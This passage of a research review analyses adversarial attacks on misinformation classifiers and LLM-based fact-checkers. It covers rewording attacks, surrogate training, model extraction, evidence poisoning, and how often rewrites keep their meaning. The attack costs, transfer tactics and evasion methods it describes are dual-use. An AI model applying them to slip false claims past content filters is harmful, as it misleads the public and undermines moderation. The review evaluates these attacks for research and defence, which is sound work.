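| News | XARELLO | 0.61 (256) | 0.34 (564) | 0.53 (374) |
| Propaganda | BERT-ATTACK | 0.53 (61) | 0.43 (80) | 0.46 (78) |
| Propaganda | XARELLO | 0.63 (15) | 0.51 (30) | 0.70 (15) |
| Fact checking | BERT-ATTACK | 0.60 (133) | 0.53 (147) | 0.57 (192) |
| Fact checking | XARELLO | 0.82 (5) | 0.77 (7) | 0.78 (7) |
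| Rumours | BERT-ATTACK | 0.29 (986) | 0.18 (774) | 0.30 (703) |
| Rumours | XARELLO | 0.65 (84) | 0.23 (632) | 0.31 (539) |

XARELLO reduces the number of queries most on fact checking. Against BERT, it succeeded on 99.5% of the texts with an average of 7.4 queries, while BERT-ATTACK succeeded on 77% with 147. When Przybyła and colleagues tested XARELLO without adaptation, it succeeded on 86% with 74 queries. Its search method, which does not rank the words first, therefore roughly halves the number of queries, and adaptation then reduces it by a factor of ten.

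On news articles, XARELLO scored lower than BERT-ATTACK against all three classifiers. Against the BERT classifier, it succeeded on 58% of the articles, while BERT-ATTACK succeeded on 97%. An article that fills the classifier's window of 512 tokens (words or parts of words) has 10,240 possible replacements, and five of them are rarely enough to change the decision. The network therefore seldom receives the full reward during adaptation, so it has few successes to learn from.

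Rumour threads are also long, and the gains against BERT and Gemma were small in the untargeted setting. But in the targeted setting, XARELLO got every flagged rumour past Gemma with an average of 46 queries, while BERT-ATTACK got 93% past with an average of 259. Against the BiLSTM, XARELLO got every flagged rumour past with fewer than six queries per rumour.

XARELLO averaged 0.58 against Gemma and 0.46 against BERT across the four tasks, although the two scores were almost the same on fact checking. Przybyła and colleagues describe Gemma as the most vulnerable of the three models, but XARELLO's average against the BiLSTM was higher, at 0.68. They suggest the training sets may have been too small for a model of Gemma's size.

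They also examined 67 of XARELLO's successful rewrites of propaganda sentences. Many replaced part of a word and left a misspelling that a reader might overlook, such as "hypoclipically" for "hypocritically". Others replaced a loaded word with a neutral one, so that "that type of injustice" became "that type of work". This removes the accusation and perhaps the propaganda too, in which case the classifier would be right to change its decision. Some rewrites were nonsense, such as "from the my us" for "from the american people".

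### What the adaptation costs

For fact checking, XARELLO trained on 3,200 texts in 20 passes, using 5 to 25 queries per text each time, for a total of 320,000 to 1.6 million queries. Testing it on 400 other texts after each pass added between 40,000 and 200,000. The lower figures assume that the first replacement succeeds in every attempt, but XARELLO began close to 25 queries per text on every task and improved from there, so the true total is well above the minimum. An attacker who stored the classifier's answers could avoid repeating queries for identical versions.

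If adaptation takes A queries, and an attack then takes q queries per text instead of b, the attacker breaks even after

A / (b − q)

texts. For fact checking against BERT, the lower estimate is 360,000 / (146.7 − 7.4), or about 2,600 texts. The table gives the same calculation for three tasks, with BERT as the victim.

| Task | Adaptation queries | Queries saved per text | Texts needed to break even |
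|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 332,000 to 1.66 million | 50 | 6,600 to 33,200 |
| Fact checking | 360,000 to 1.8 million | 139 | 2,600 to 12,900 |
| Rumours | 207,000 to 1.04 million | 143 | 1,500 to 7,300 |

On news, XARELLO would never make up for the queries it used to adapt to BERT. It made fewer queries per article than BERT-ATTACK but failed so often that it used 968 queries per successful rewrite, compared with 672 for BERT-ATTACK.

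An attacker may still have reasons to prepare even if preparation uses more queries than it saves. They can practise on old or unimportant texts so that they need fewer queries when a story is urgent. They may also care more about avoiding repeated versions of the same post than about the total number of queries.

Practising on a live platform would be difficult, though. At X's limit of 50 original posts a day for unverified accounts, one account would need almost 20 years to make 360,000 queries, and 1,000 accounts would need about a week. The platform would also have to reveal its classifier's scores. *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025), an attack on fact-checking systems, avoids reinforcement learning partly because every round of training would require a query. XARELLO's adaptation is more plausible against a commercial service that returns scores, or against a private copy of the classifier.

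### Practising on a surrogate model

With a surrogate, the attacker can run a long search privately and submit only the result. This works if the rewrite transfers, or also fools the victim. The transfer rate is usually the share of rewrites that fool the victim among those that fooled the surrogate. If an attack fools the surrogate on 80% of texts and the transfer rate is 40%, submitting one rewrite per text succeeds on 32% of all texts.

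Studies have found considerable transfer of adversarial examples between text classifiers. Przybyła and colleagues, defending the publication of their code, write that such examples "are not transferable" and would work only on the classifiers they were made for, but they did not test this. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, compared 63 classifiers that sorted news items by topic. Rewrites by PWWS, the synonym-based attack, transferred at an average rate of 35%. The rate was 40% between members of the BERT family, but 19% from LSTMs, a simpler type of network, to that family. *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction* (2024) reports higher success rates, above 80%, for its rewrites exchanged between BERT and a small network called TextCNN.

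The statement about transfer is therefore too strong, although a single rewrite will often fail. An attacker who can submit several different rewrites needs only one of them to transfer. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. It attacks four surrogates at once and combines their scores using several sets of weights, so that it doesn't depend too heavily on any one surrogate. It replaces more words than it is allowed to, then restores the originals that matter least. From about 40 candidates, it picks the ten that look most likely to transfer because they still fool the surrogates after small further changes in wording.

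The table compares its success against BERT with that of the best of six attacks that query the victim during their search.

| Texts | SEP-Attack, 10 submissions | Best query-based attack, 100 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 70.2% | 63.1% |
| News items, by topic | 58.8% | 40.5% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.0% | 45.9% |
| Long film reviews | 99.1% | 45.4% |

SEP-Attack did better with a tenth of the queries, and its advantage was greatest on long texts, where using surrogates to find the important words saves the most queries. The final selection seems to matter little, since leaving it out only lowered success on news items from 58.8% to 58.4%.

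These surrogates were trained for the same task as the victim, on the same collection of texts, an advantage an outsider might not have. Liu and colleagues also tested SEP-Attack with 100 Yelp reviews on two commercial services whose training data they did not control. It succeeded on 75% of the reviews against Google Cloud and 64% against Alibaba Cloud. However, judging whether a review is positive or negative is easier to imitate than applying a platform's own definition of misinformation.

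*Q-FAKER* better shows what happens when the training data differ. It trains its surrogate on a different dataset for the same kind of task and submits one rewrite per text. It succeeded on 55% and 43% of the texts in two datasets of sensitive information, but on only 5% and 0.7% in two spam datasets. It keeps only the first half of each text and has a language model write the rest, so a successful rewrite may not convey the original message.

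The closest evidence for misinformation comes from *MALCOM* (2020), which trains an attack on a surrogate fake-news detector and then uses it against five other detectors, succeeding up to 90% of the time. But MALCOM adds a reader's comment instead of rewording the article, so its results may not carry over to an author who has to reword a blocked post.

### Copying the victim

An attacker without similar training data can submit a large collection of texts to the victim classifier, record the results, and train a surrogate to reproduce them. He, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, did this for four topic or sentiment classifiers, using texts from different sources than the victims' training data. They made between 7,098 and 520,000 queries, depending on the task, then used the surrogates to choose words to misspell.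 The victims misclassified between 36% and 65% of the resulting texts.

For a given task, more queries usually increased transfer, but across tasks the largest number of queries did not produce the most. The smallest set, 7,098 queries, led to a transfer rate of 65%, while 520,000 queries for Yelp reviews led to only 36%. Making five times as many queries raised these rates to 77% and 43%.

He and colleagues also tested victims that returned only their decisions. The transfer rates then fell to between 22% and 51%, so hiding the scores makes copying less effective but doesn't prevent it. The attacker also benefits from knowing what kind of model to train. When the victim was the standard version of BERT, a surrogate of the same size gave a transfer rate of 48% on news topics, and a larger one gave 37%.

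At 50 posts a day, 7,098 queries would take one account 142 days. This is far less than XARELLO's adaptation would need, and the attacker could reuse the surrogate for any number of later texts. But posts that stayed up unreviewed would give the surrogate wrong labels to train on.

### What happens when the platform updates its classifier

An update to the classifier can make any of this preparation less useful. XARELLO is especially affected because its network learns the weaknesses of one classifier. In their later study of TREPAT, Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that the approach "might not be possible if the victim is updated frequently". If a platform updated its fact-checking classifier every 30 days, an attacker posting 50 times a day from each account would need at least 240 accounts, or 1,200 at the higher estimate, to finish adapting by the next update, and would then have no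 time left to use what they had learned.

Routine retraining of the victim would also make a copy built from its answers outdated, though the copy might still work as an ordinary surrogate for the same task. Retraining should least affect a surrogate trained on public data, because it never depended on a particular version of the victim.

How much an update helps also depends on what the platform changes, and may depend on which attack it faces. Yuan and colleagues compared transfer to a classifier that differed from the surrogate only in its random starting values with transfer to classifiers of other designs. For PWWS on news topics, changing how the classifier splits text into words or characters lowered the transfer rate by a further 29 percentage points. Changing the type of network lowered it by 20 points, and changing the number of layers by 7. For another attack that uses a genetic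 search, none of these changes made a difference of more than 5 points.

Some weaknesses come from the training data and could remain even if the model were replaced entirely. Yuan and colleagues counted how often each word in the training texts appeared with each label. Without consulting any classifier, they replaced words typical of the correct label with synonyms more typical of another label. This changed BERT's decision on 20% of news items and 45% of film reviews. Using a group of surrogate models to choose the replacements raised these rates to 33% and 58%, still without querying BERT.

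Such rules can be crude, since they allowed up to 30% of the words to change. In one example that fooled all 63 classifiers, "President Bush" became "Chairman Bush". But their success suggests that retraining on the same texts may not be enough, because the new classifier can learn the same associations between words and labels. Adding different training texts would make it less likely to learn them.

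Some evidence also comes from outside text classification. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), retraining a file-type classifier from different random values reduced an attack's success from 90% to 35%, but training more surrogates recovered much of the loss. *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (2024) points out that each new version of a model can face attacks built using all the earlier ones, so an attacker may also benefit from keeping old versions.

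None of these studies followed a deployed misinformation classifier through its updates, so they do not show whether a weakness an attacker has found typically lasts for days or months. The attacker also may not know when an update has happened. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports that the makers of Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity, said they could not announce every update and that scores might change without notice. An attacker relying on old preparation might discover an update only after several rewrites had failed, and a few failures could also be bad luck.

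## Tests on working fact-checking systems

The attacks described so far each had to fool a single classifier. In BODEGA's fact-checking task, for example, the classifier receives the relevant Wikipedia sentences along with the claim. A working fact-checking system has to find its own evidence. An attacker can therefore try to disrupt that search as well as fool the classifier, but disguising the style of a claim may not be enough to mislead the system.

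### How evidence-based systems work

Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, a survey of the field, divide the process into four stages:

1. **Claim detection** picks out statements that are worth checking.
2. **Evidence retrieval** searches for material that bears on the claim.
3. **Verdict prediction** compares the claim with that material and decides whether it is true.
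4. **Justification** explains the verdict. Some systems leave this out.

Attacks mostly aim at retrieval and the verdict. If R(x) is the evidence retrieved for a claim x, and V(x, E) is the verdict on x given evidence E, the system's answer is

f(x) = V(x, R(x))

The claim appears twice in this formula, so a rewrite x* can change the answer in two ways. The search may return different evidence, or the comparison may go wrong even though the evidence is the same. The survey cites a 2021 experiment in which researchers rewrote FEVER claims as casual conversation. One search tool found 90% of the relevant pages with the original claims and 72% with the rewritten ones.

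*LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2026) measured the two effects separately. A small language model rewrote claims using 15 persuasion techniques, such as slogans, appeals to popularity and deliberate vagueness. In one test, the classifier received the correct evidence, so retrieval could not fail. The table shows how often a randomly chosen rewrite of a FEVER claim caused an error, among claims the classifier had originally judged correctly.

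| Error | Without evidence | With correct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| False claim judged true | 31% | 7% |
| True claim judged false | 22% | 39% |

With correct evidence, the classifier caught most false claims but rejected many more true ones. Its overall accuracy with evidence fell from 94% to 76%, mostly because of these rejections, which would not help someone spreading falsehoods.

Attacks succeed more often when the attacker can try several rewrites. For 76% of the false FEVER claims, at least one of the 15 rewrites passed as true despite the correct evidence. On a second dataset, with more evidence per claim, the figure was 43%. Leite and colleagues used the classifier's scores to find the most damaging rewrite, but an attacker who sees only the labels could find a successful one by submitting all 15 in turn.

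Making claims vaguer did the most damage to both the classifier and the evidence search. Averaged over the two datasets, it got 27% of false claims past the classifier. It also cut the share of the correct evidence among the top five search results by 54 percentage points for a search that matches words, and by 44 points for one that compares meanings. Repeating part of the claim fooled the classifier on 17% of false claims but hardly affected the search, because the claim kept all its original words.

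One of the vague rewrites replaced "Thanksgiving" with "holiday season". A vague claim is harder to refute partly because it is less specific, and a vague version of a false claim can be true. Annotators checked a sample and found that fewer than 1.5% of the rewrites had switched between true and false. However, Leite and colleagues kept any technique for which more than 80% of the sampled claims retained their label, so some of the rewrites that did not switch may have become impossible to check.

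### CAMOUFLAGE

Most of the claim attacks in the survey by Liu and colleagues were tested on FEVER, which uses a fixed collection of Wikipedia pages. *CAMOUFLAGE* tested complete systems on 500 political claims that the website PolitiFact had already checked. The attack has the same design as the one by Bethany and colleagues described earlier, with label-only access and at most ten queries per claim. A rewrite counted as a success only if it also passed automatic checks of its meaning and readability.

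Two of the four systems, ICL and Verifact, were academic designs that the researchers rebuilt with Google search, using a cheap language model for Verifact. The other two, ClaimBuster and Perplexity, were public services. ClaimBuster, which a research team runs, is one of the oldest automated fact-checkers. Perplexity is a commercial service that answers questions by searching the web, and the researchers used its fastest and cheapest model.

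The table gives attack success rates among the claims that each system originally judged correctly. "Fixed instructions" is the version of the attack that did not learn from its failures, and "revised instructions" is the version that did.

| System | Accuracy on original claims | Best older attack | Fixed instructions | Revised instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | 71% | 4% | 20% | 30% |
| Verifact | 82% | 2% | 36% | 40% |
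| ClaimBuster | 61% | 27% | 95% | 97% |
| Perplexity | 86% | 1% | 15% | 20% |

The results for ICL, Verifact and Perplexity also match those of Bethany and colleagues. The two papers appear to describe the same experiment, so they do not confirm each other.

The average success rate was 46.9%, but it falls to 30.2% without ClaimBuster. ClaimBuster can answer that it has "not enough information", and it often did so when it received a rewrite. The researchers counted this as a wrong answer because the claims were supposed to be checkable. That makes sense if a platform removes only the claims that its fact-checker calls false, since the rewrite would then stay up, but less sense if the platform passes unresolved claims to a person. Because the 97% success rate against ClaimBuster includes these answers, it does not show how often ClaimBuster mistook a false claim for a true one.

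About 85% of the claims in the full collection are false, so a program that called every claim false would be almost as accurate as Perplexity, and no rewrite could change its answer. Perplexity did better than that on measures that give true and false claims equal weight, but neither high accuracy on this collection nor a low attack success rate shows by itself that a system checks claims well.

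The researchers acknowledge that the comparison with older attacks, such as TextFooler and DeepWordBug, is uneven. These methods need scores, which the four systems did not provide, so the researchers developed the older attacks' rewrites on a surrogate, a RoBERTa classifier trained on similar political claims. The surrogate does not search for evidence, so a word swap that fools it may exploit a reliance on wording that the real systems don't share. The low success rates show that such rewrites transfer badly, but not how the older methods would perform with scores from the systems themselves.

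The version with fixed instructions is a better comparison because it was tested on the same systems with the same number of queries. It averaged 41.4%, or 23.5% without ClaimBuster, so learning from rejections added fairly little, as expected from the earlier argument about them.

Successful rewrites were 28% to 54% longer than the originals and harder to read. They also used more hedging words, such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". The researchers recorded only the systems' final answers, so it isn't clear whether this wording misled the search or the comparison. Hedging can also weaken the claim. "The senator reportedly took the money" may be true even if the senator did not take it, so a fact-checker that accepts it has not necessarily made a mistake.

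### DECEIVE-AFC

In *DECEIVE-AFC*, Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked three research systems that use language models to search the web. HiSS splits a claim into smaller ones and checks each with a series of questions. LEMMA writes several search queries and adds the results to its reasoning. DEFAME also chooses which tools to use and how deeply to search.

The attack reworded each claim for up to ten rounds against a surrogate, a version of GPT-4o with web search, without using feedback from the three target systems. Each target then judged only one rewrite per claim. The test set had 1,642 claims, split almost evenly between true and false. Ou and colleagues replaced a claim only if a rewrite passed their checks of meaning.

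| System | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success | Best spelling-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | 90.5% | 57.4% | 36.6% | Not reported |
| HiSS | 77.5% | 61.9% | 19.5% | 8.5% |
| LEMMA | 66.1% | 51.1% | 18.8% | 12.1% |
| DEFAME | 78.7% | 53.7% | 31.4% | 8.9% |

The paper's abstract gives only the result for DEFAME, which had the largest fall of the three targets. LEMMA and DEFAME ended up close to the 50% expected from guessing. The success rates are not far below those of CAMOUFLAGE against the three newer systems, even though CAMOUFLAGE could make ten queries to its actual target. The tests used different claims, systems and checks of meaning, so a closer comparison isn't possible. This is a general problem with such attacks, for which Liu and colleagues found no shared framework with standard models, measures and limits. *Large Language Models in Misinformation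 Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls for evaluations that account for the attacker's budget.

It is also unclear how many of these successes would help someone spread misinformation, because Ou and colleagues count errors in both directions together. If their systems behaved like the classifier in Leite and colleagues' test, many of the errors would be true claims judged false.

The surrogate could also often find a published fact-check containing the original claim and its verdict, which Ou and colleagues give as the reason for its high accuracy before the attack. Some rewrites may therefore have worked by making that article harder to find. The same could be true of CAMOUFLAGE, whose claims came from PolitiFact. No such article exists for a new rumour, so these results may apply more to recycled falsehoods than to new ones.

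### Rewrites that change the claim

Ou and colleagues required rewrites to stay closer to the original meaning during development than in the final count of successes. During development, an automatic similarity score had to reach 0.85, and a language model had to find that the original and the rewrite implied each other. For the final count, a score of 0.7 was enough, as long as the two texts did not contradict each other. People checked the cases that met only the looser standard, but the paper does not report how many there were or how often the checkers agreed.

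The looser rule allows a rewrite to drop the false part of a claim, because dropping it does not contradict the claim. If a film came out in 2007, the false claim "the film came out in 2010" could be rewritten as "the film came out", which is true but does not contradict the original.

When Ou and colleagues switched off the meaning check during development, 43.3% of the rewrites changed the surrogate's verdict, but only 23.1% also passed the final test of meaning. With the check on, the figures were 42.1% and 36.6%. Counting only changed verdicts would have made the two versions look almost equally successful.

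*AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how far attack success rates can mislead. Two language models rewrote 400 false FEVER claims in five ways, with the evidence kept the same. One claim gave 2010 as the year of the film *Reign Over Me*, which came out in 2007. One rewrite corrected the year, and the classifier stopped rejecting the claim. A conventional success rate counts this correction as a successful attack.

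Their alternative breaks the original claim into simple statements, including details such as dates and quantities. A rewrite counts only if every statement still follows from it. This automatic test agreed with human experts on 87.5% of 400 examples. In the most extreme case, it reduced the success rate from 78.4% to 0.27%, or one claim out of 375. The rewrites in that case were designed to remove or weaken details, so a drop this large is not typical. CAMOUFLAGE and DECEIVE-AFC both screened their rewrites for meaning, which should make their figures less inflated, but neither used a test this strict.

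### Attacks that plant false evidence

An attacker can also leave the claim alone and tamper with the evidence the system reads. Liu and colleagues list 13 such attacks and 38 that change or invent claims. Evidence attacks test whether a system can recognise bad evidence, so their success rates are a poor measure of how well it resists rewording.

*Debate to Deceive* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that has two language-model agents argue for and against a claim, then uses the debate to produce a persuasive passage for the wrong verdict. With Qwen3-32B as the fact-checker, the attack succeeded 98.8% of the time. But the researchers put the passage straight into the evidence field, with nothing to contradict it. The result shows that a model designed to rely on the evidence it receives needs protection from planted text. The experiment did not test how often an attacker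 could get a passage into the search results, or whether the passage would still mislead the model alongside accurate sources.

Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, included the retrieval step. They added false passages to a collection of evidence until these made up 3.1% to 7.4% of it. In the worst case, the passages made up 35% of the search results. However, they contaminated only the evidence used to train the fact-checker, and tested it with clean evidence. Its F-score fell by up to 46.9%, from 0.28 to 0.15 on a task with six possible verdicts. This figure matches CAMOUFLAGE's average only by coincidence, since it is a relative loss of performance and CAMOUFLAGE's is a share of claims.

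*Fact2Fiction* (2025) attacks systems such as DEFAME, which split a claim into smaller ones before checking it. The attack plants false passages that address those smaller claims, and it succeeded 8.9% to 21.2% more often than an earlier method of planting evidence.

Researchers disagree about how realistic it is for an attacker to control the evidence. Ou and colleagues attack only the claim because they consider evidence hard to control when a system searches the open web. Qazi and colleagues cite work from 2024 which found that someone could insert malicious material into widely used datasets, including snapshots of Wikipedia, for less than $60. Both can be right, because corrupting part of a stored collection is a different task from getting a false page to the top of a live search for one particular claim.

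### The ethics of testing live services

In their paper on TREPAT, Przybyła and colleagues call the simulated nature of their research a strong limitation but see no clear alternative. A successful attack on a real platform would publish misinformation, which they argue could do significant harm. They add that such tests would break the services' terms and be illegal in most countries. They cite no law, and breaking a website's terms is not always a crime, so whether such tests are legal probably depends on the country and on what the researchers do.

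Much of the harm they describe comes from publication, but the public does not see a claim that a researcher submits to ClaimBuster or Perplexity. The number of queries was also modest, at most about 4,300 to Perplexity for each version of the attack. Tests like these could still break a service's terms or use up the resources of a small research team. The main text of the CAMOUFLAGE paper does not discuss these issues or mention whether the researchers contacted the two services.

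Przybyła and colleagues made TREPAT depend on scores because publishing a working attack is risky. CAMOUFLAGE needs only the decision, and its paper includes the full instructions for its language models. Huang and colleagues describe their method but withhold the code and prompts, which makes misuse harder but also makes the results harder for other researchers to check.

Even the defensive purpose of this work is open to dispute. Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that many people consider automatic content filtering unethical and compare it to censorship. A more robust filter would stop more propagandists, but people whose posts the platform had blocked unfairly would also find it harder to get around.

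### What fact-checkers reveal about a platform's filter

A platform can avoid most of these problems by attacking a private copy of its own system. Outside researchers usually have no copy, so a public fact-checker may be the closest substitute they can test, though how closely it resembles the platform's filter depends on the filter.

Classifiers for propaganda or hyperpartisan news judge a text by its wording, without looking up evidence. Liu and colleagues exclude them from their survey because fact-checking, by definition, involves searching for evidence. Attack success rates against Perplexity or DEFAME therefore can't be used as estimates for these classifiers, and may well be too low. In Leite and colleagues' test, a random rewrite of a false claim was more than four times as likely to get past the classifier when it had no evidence.

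The results are more relevant to a platform that checks posts using a language model with web search. Meta's second check on some posts uses language models, but it does not necessarily involve a search.

An attacker can also query a fact-checking service much more easily than a platform, because the service answers immediately and in private. The attacker could test rewrites there and post only the final version on a platform. DECEIVE-AFC suggests that this could work, since its rewrites often fooled systems that had not been used to develop them.

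Finally, CAMOUFLAGE and DECEIVE-AFC both gave the systems one isolated claim at a time and asked for a verdict. Neither tested the claim-detection stage in Liu and colleagues' scheme, where a platform first has to notice that a post contains a claim worth checking. An author who hides a false claim in a long personal story might get it past the platform without any fact-checker examining it.

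## Whether readers find the meaning unchanged

A rewrite that fools a classifier is little use to its author if readers no longer get the original message. Asking people to check this is slow and expensive, as *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) notes, so most researchers use software instead. The few studies that did ask people show the software can be badly wrong.

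### What automatic measures capture

BODEGA's character score is based on Levenshtein distance, which suits rewrites that rely on visual resemblance but doesn't measure changes in meaning. Changing "homes" to "houses" takes two edits and changing 1986 to 1987 takes one, so the synonym counts as the larger change, even though it is harmless and the new year made a claim about a film false.

BLEURT should do better, because its developers trained it partly on artificial examples of changed meaning, including contradictions, so adding "not" to a sentence should lower the score a good deal. Przybyła and colleagues chose BLEURT for BODEGA because it matches human judgement better than other popular measures. They tried two alternatives on their own tasks, but found no decisive evidence that any of the three was best.

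Averaging can hide a damaging change. For fact checking, BODEGA rates the claim and the evidence separately and takes the mean. If an attack leaves the evidence unchanged (a rating of 1) but changes the claim enough to lower its rating to 0.6, the text still scores 0.8. In a news article of 20 sentences, a rating of 0 for one sentence would lower the average only to 0.95. That small drop is reasonable if the sentence is minor, but not if it contains the main point.

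Many other studies use embedding similarity. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, u or v, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Texts about the same thing get similar lists of numbers, so a rewrite can score as similar even if it gets a year or name wrong. In 2020, Morris, Lifland and colleagues, in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, examined two attacks that replace words with synonyms and accept only rewrites above a similarity threshold. The rewrites often changed the meaning, and 38% introduced grammatical errors. Surveys of human readers indicated that the thresholds would have to be much higher to preserve the meaning.

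*Q-FAKER* combines embedding similarity with a count of new grammatical errors and with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. The error count and perplexity test whether a rewrite reads well, so a rewrite can do well on both and still make a different claim from the original.

### The best rewrites in BODEGA

Przybyła and colleagues read 80 of BERT-ATTACK's successful rewrites themselves, 20 from each task, and sorted them by the kind of change.

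| Task | Same meaning | Typing or grammar error | Small change in meaning | Change only in minor sentences | Meaning lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 6 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 1 |
| Propaganda | 10 | 9 | 1 | – | 0 |
| Fact checking | 2 | 11 | 2 | – | 5 |
| Rumours | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 8 |

Readers judged that 66 of the 80 rewrites (82.5%) kept the original meaning. This figure is close to a best case, because the sample was the 20 rewrites with the highest BODEGA scores for each task, and the classifier under attack was the BiLSTM, the easiest of the four to fool. The paper gives no measure of agreement between readers.

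The differences between tasks are more informative, although 20 texts per task is a small sample. News articles repeat their message, so altering one word rarely changes the meaning. In a rumour thread the replies often go off topic, and a change to the opening post can alter what the whole thread is about. Propaganda sentences kept their meaning even after clumsy edits. One rewrite accused two people of making a problem worse "in their attempt to explained it away", which is ungrammatical but makes the same accusation as the original.

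### Ratings from the 2024 competition

The organisers of the InCrediblAE competition collected a larger set of ratings. Przybyła and colleagues drew 100 successful rewrites at random from each of the six teams, all from the fact-checking task and made against the RoBERTa classifier. Six contestants and six organisers served as raters, and one contestant and one organiser compared each rewrite with its original and decided whether it kept the meaning, changed it or made no sense. Another organiser settled disagreements. The instructions gave an altered name, year or place as an example of changed meaning.

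The first two raters reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.52. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of cases on which the raters agreed and p_e is the share expected by chance. If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, a kappa of 0.52 means that they agreed on 76% of the pairs. Judging whether a short claim still means the same is evidently hard even for people who work on the problem.

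Since the raters saw only rewrites that had fooled the classifier, their results can correct the automatic ones. The share of all texts on which an attack both changed the decision and kept the meaning is

confusion score × share of successful rewrites that kept the meaning

*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) had already proposed a "real" attack success rate, after finding that many supposed adversarial examples changed the meaning. The table applies the correction to the competition. The last column shows the number of queries per usable rewrite, calculated as the mean number of queries per text divided by the corrected success rate.

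| Team | BODEGA score | BLEURT similarity | Confusion score | Meaning kept | Corrected success | Queries per usable rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMU_NLP | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 96% | 0.65 | 310 |
| TurQUaz | 0.71 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 62% | 0.62 | 150 |
| SINAI | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 99% | 0.50 | 90 |
| Palöri | 0.66 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 14% | 0.14 | 840 |
| OpenFact | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 11% | 0.11 | Not reported |
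| TextTrojaners | 0.82 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 7% | 0.07 | 7,100 |

TextTrojaners and OpenFact, which had the two best BODEGA scores, rank lowest when readers judge whether the meaning is unchanged. The scores of MMU_NLP and TurQUaz are too close to show which is better, since a share of 62% from 100 pairs has a margin of error of almost 10 points. The gap between the top three teams and the others is much too large to be due to sampling error.

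By BLEURT score, TextTrojaners' rewrites were closer to their originals than MMU_NLP's were, but the raters accepted 7% of TextTrojaners' rewrites and 96% of MMU_NLP's.

The reversal comes from what the attacks change. OpenFact often replaced dates and places, which are usually the substance of a factual claim. TextTrojaners chose replacements to fit the surrounding text, whether or not they resembled the original words, and sometimes deleted words without repairing the sentence. SINAI's homoglyphs and MMU_NLP's character changes mostly left words readable, but raters often found TurQUaz's split words unintelligible.

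A classifier can be wrong to change its decision even when the rewrite changes the meaning. For example, an attack might turn "David Bowie only sold records in Jamaica" into "David Bowie only sold records in Cuba". A rater would say that the meaning has changed, but the evidence refutes both versions, so a classifier that accepts the second has made a mistake. The raters did not judge whether the rewritten claims were true. OpenFact's 11% therefore shows how rarely it would have helped someone spread a particular message, but a developer looking for errors in the classifier might still learn something from the other 89%.

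### Why news articles may be different

The raters saw only fact-checking texts, where nearly every word matters to the meaning. On news, OpenFact fooled the same RoBERTa classifier on 99% of the articles, MMU_NLP on 77% and SINAI on 41%. Even if readers accepted all of MMU_NLP's news rewrites, OpenFact would still rank higher as long as more than 78% of its own kept their meaning. That seems likely if changing one word matters as little as it did in BODEGA, where only one of the 20 news rewrites lost its meaning. But those 20 were hand-picked for their high scores and came from a different attack on a weaker classifier, so ranking the systems on news would require new ratings.

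The human evaluation of TREPAT, the attack designed for few queries, included news. Przybyła and colleagues gave two linguists 350 original texts, each with a successful rewrite by TREPAT and another by the best older method for that task and classifier. For each text, the linguists chose which rewrite better preserved the meaning and which read more naturally, without knowing which method had produced each one.

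| Task | Comparisons | Preferred TREPAT for meaning | Preferred TREPAT for naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 165 | 64% | 53% |
| Fact checking | 100 | 66% | 40% |
| Rumours | 41 | 69% | 52% |
| News | 44 | 75% | 59% |

The two linguists independently judged the same quarter of the texts. When both had a clear preference, they agreed 75% of the time about meaning and 63% about naturalness. Chance agreement would be 50%, so these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.5 and 0.26. The preference for TREPAT on meaning is clear in every task, but sampling error could explain all the differences in naturalness.

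A choice between two rewrites shows only which is better, so the preferred one may still have changed the meaning. The linguists could also answer "both" or "neither", but the percentages exclude those answers. We therefore can't use these results to fill the "meaning kept" column for a corrected ranking.

Individual examples show why TREPAT did better. In one propaganda sentence, TREPAT changed "verified facts" to "confirmed data", while BERT-ATTACK replaced the newspaper name "Guardian" with "forward", which removed a key fact and broke the grammar. TREPAT's mistakes were mostly repetitions, such as "their sincerely-held belief beliefs".

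### Language models as judges of meaning

Unlike an embedding, a language model can read the original and the rewrite and answer a direct question about them. *CAMOUFLAGE* used a small version of GPT-4o to check whether each rewrite still made the same core claim, and also required a minimum score on two similarity measures.

To set these minimums, the researchers had three graduate students judge 200 pairs of original and rewritten political claims, chosen to cover high and low similarity scores and both answers from the language model. The students' agreement on meaning was substantial, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.61. They agreed every time on whether the text was coherent. The researchers then picked thresholds strict enough that, together with the language model's checks, they let through no rewrite that the students had rejected. However, the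 combined test also threw out many rewrites the students had found acceptable.

The researchers chose the thresholds to give no false acceptances on those same 200 pairs, so that result is limited evidence of how well the checks would work on new pairs. The attack also has up to ten tries at passing the checks. If the checks wrongly passed 2% of bad rewrites, ten independent bad attempts would have an 18% chance of getting at least one through. The model that wrote the rewrites and the model that judged them were also closely related, so they might miss the same changes in meaning.

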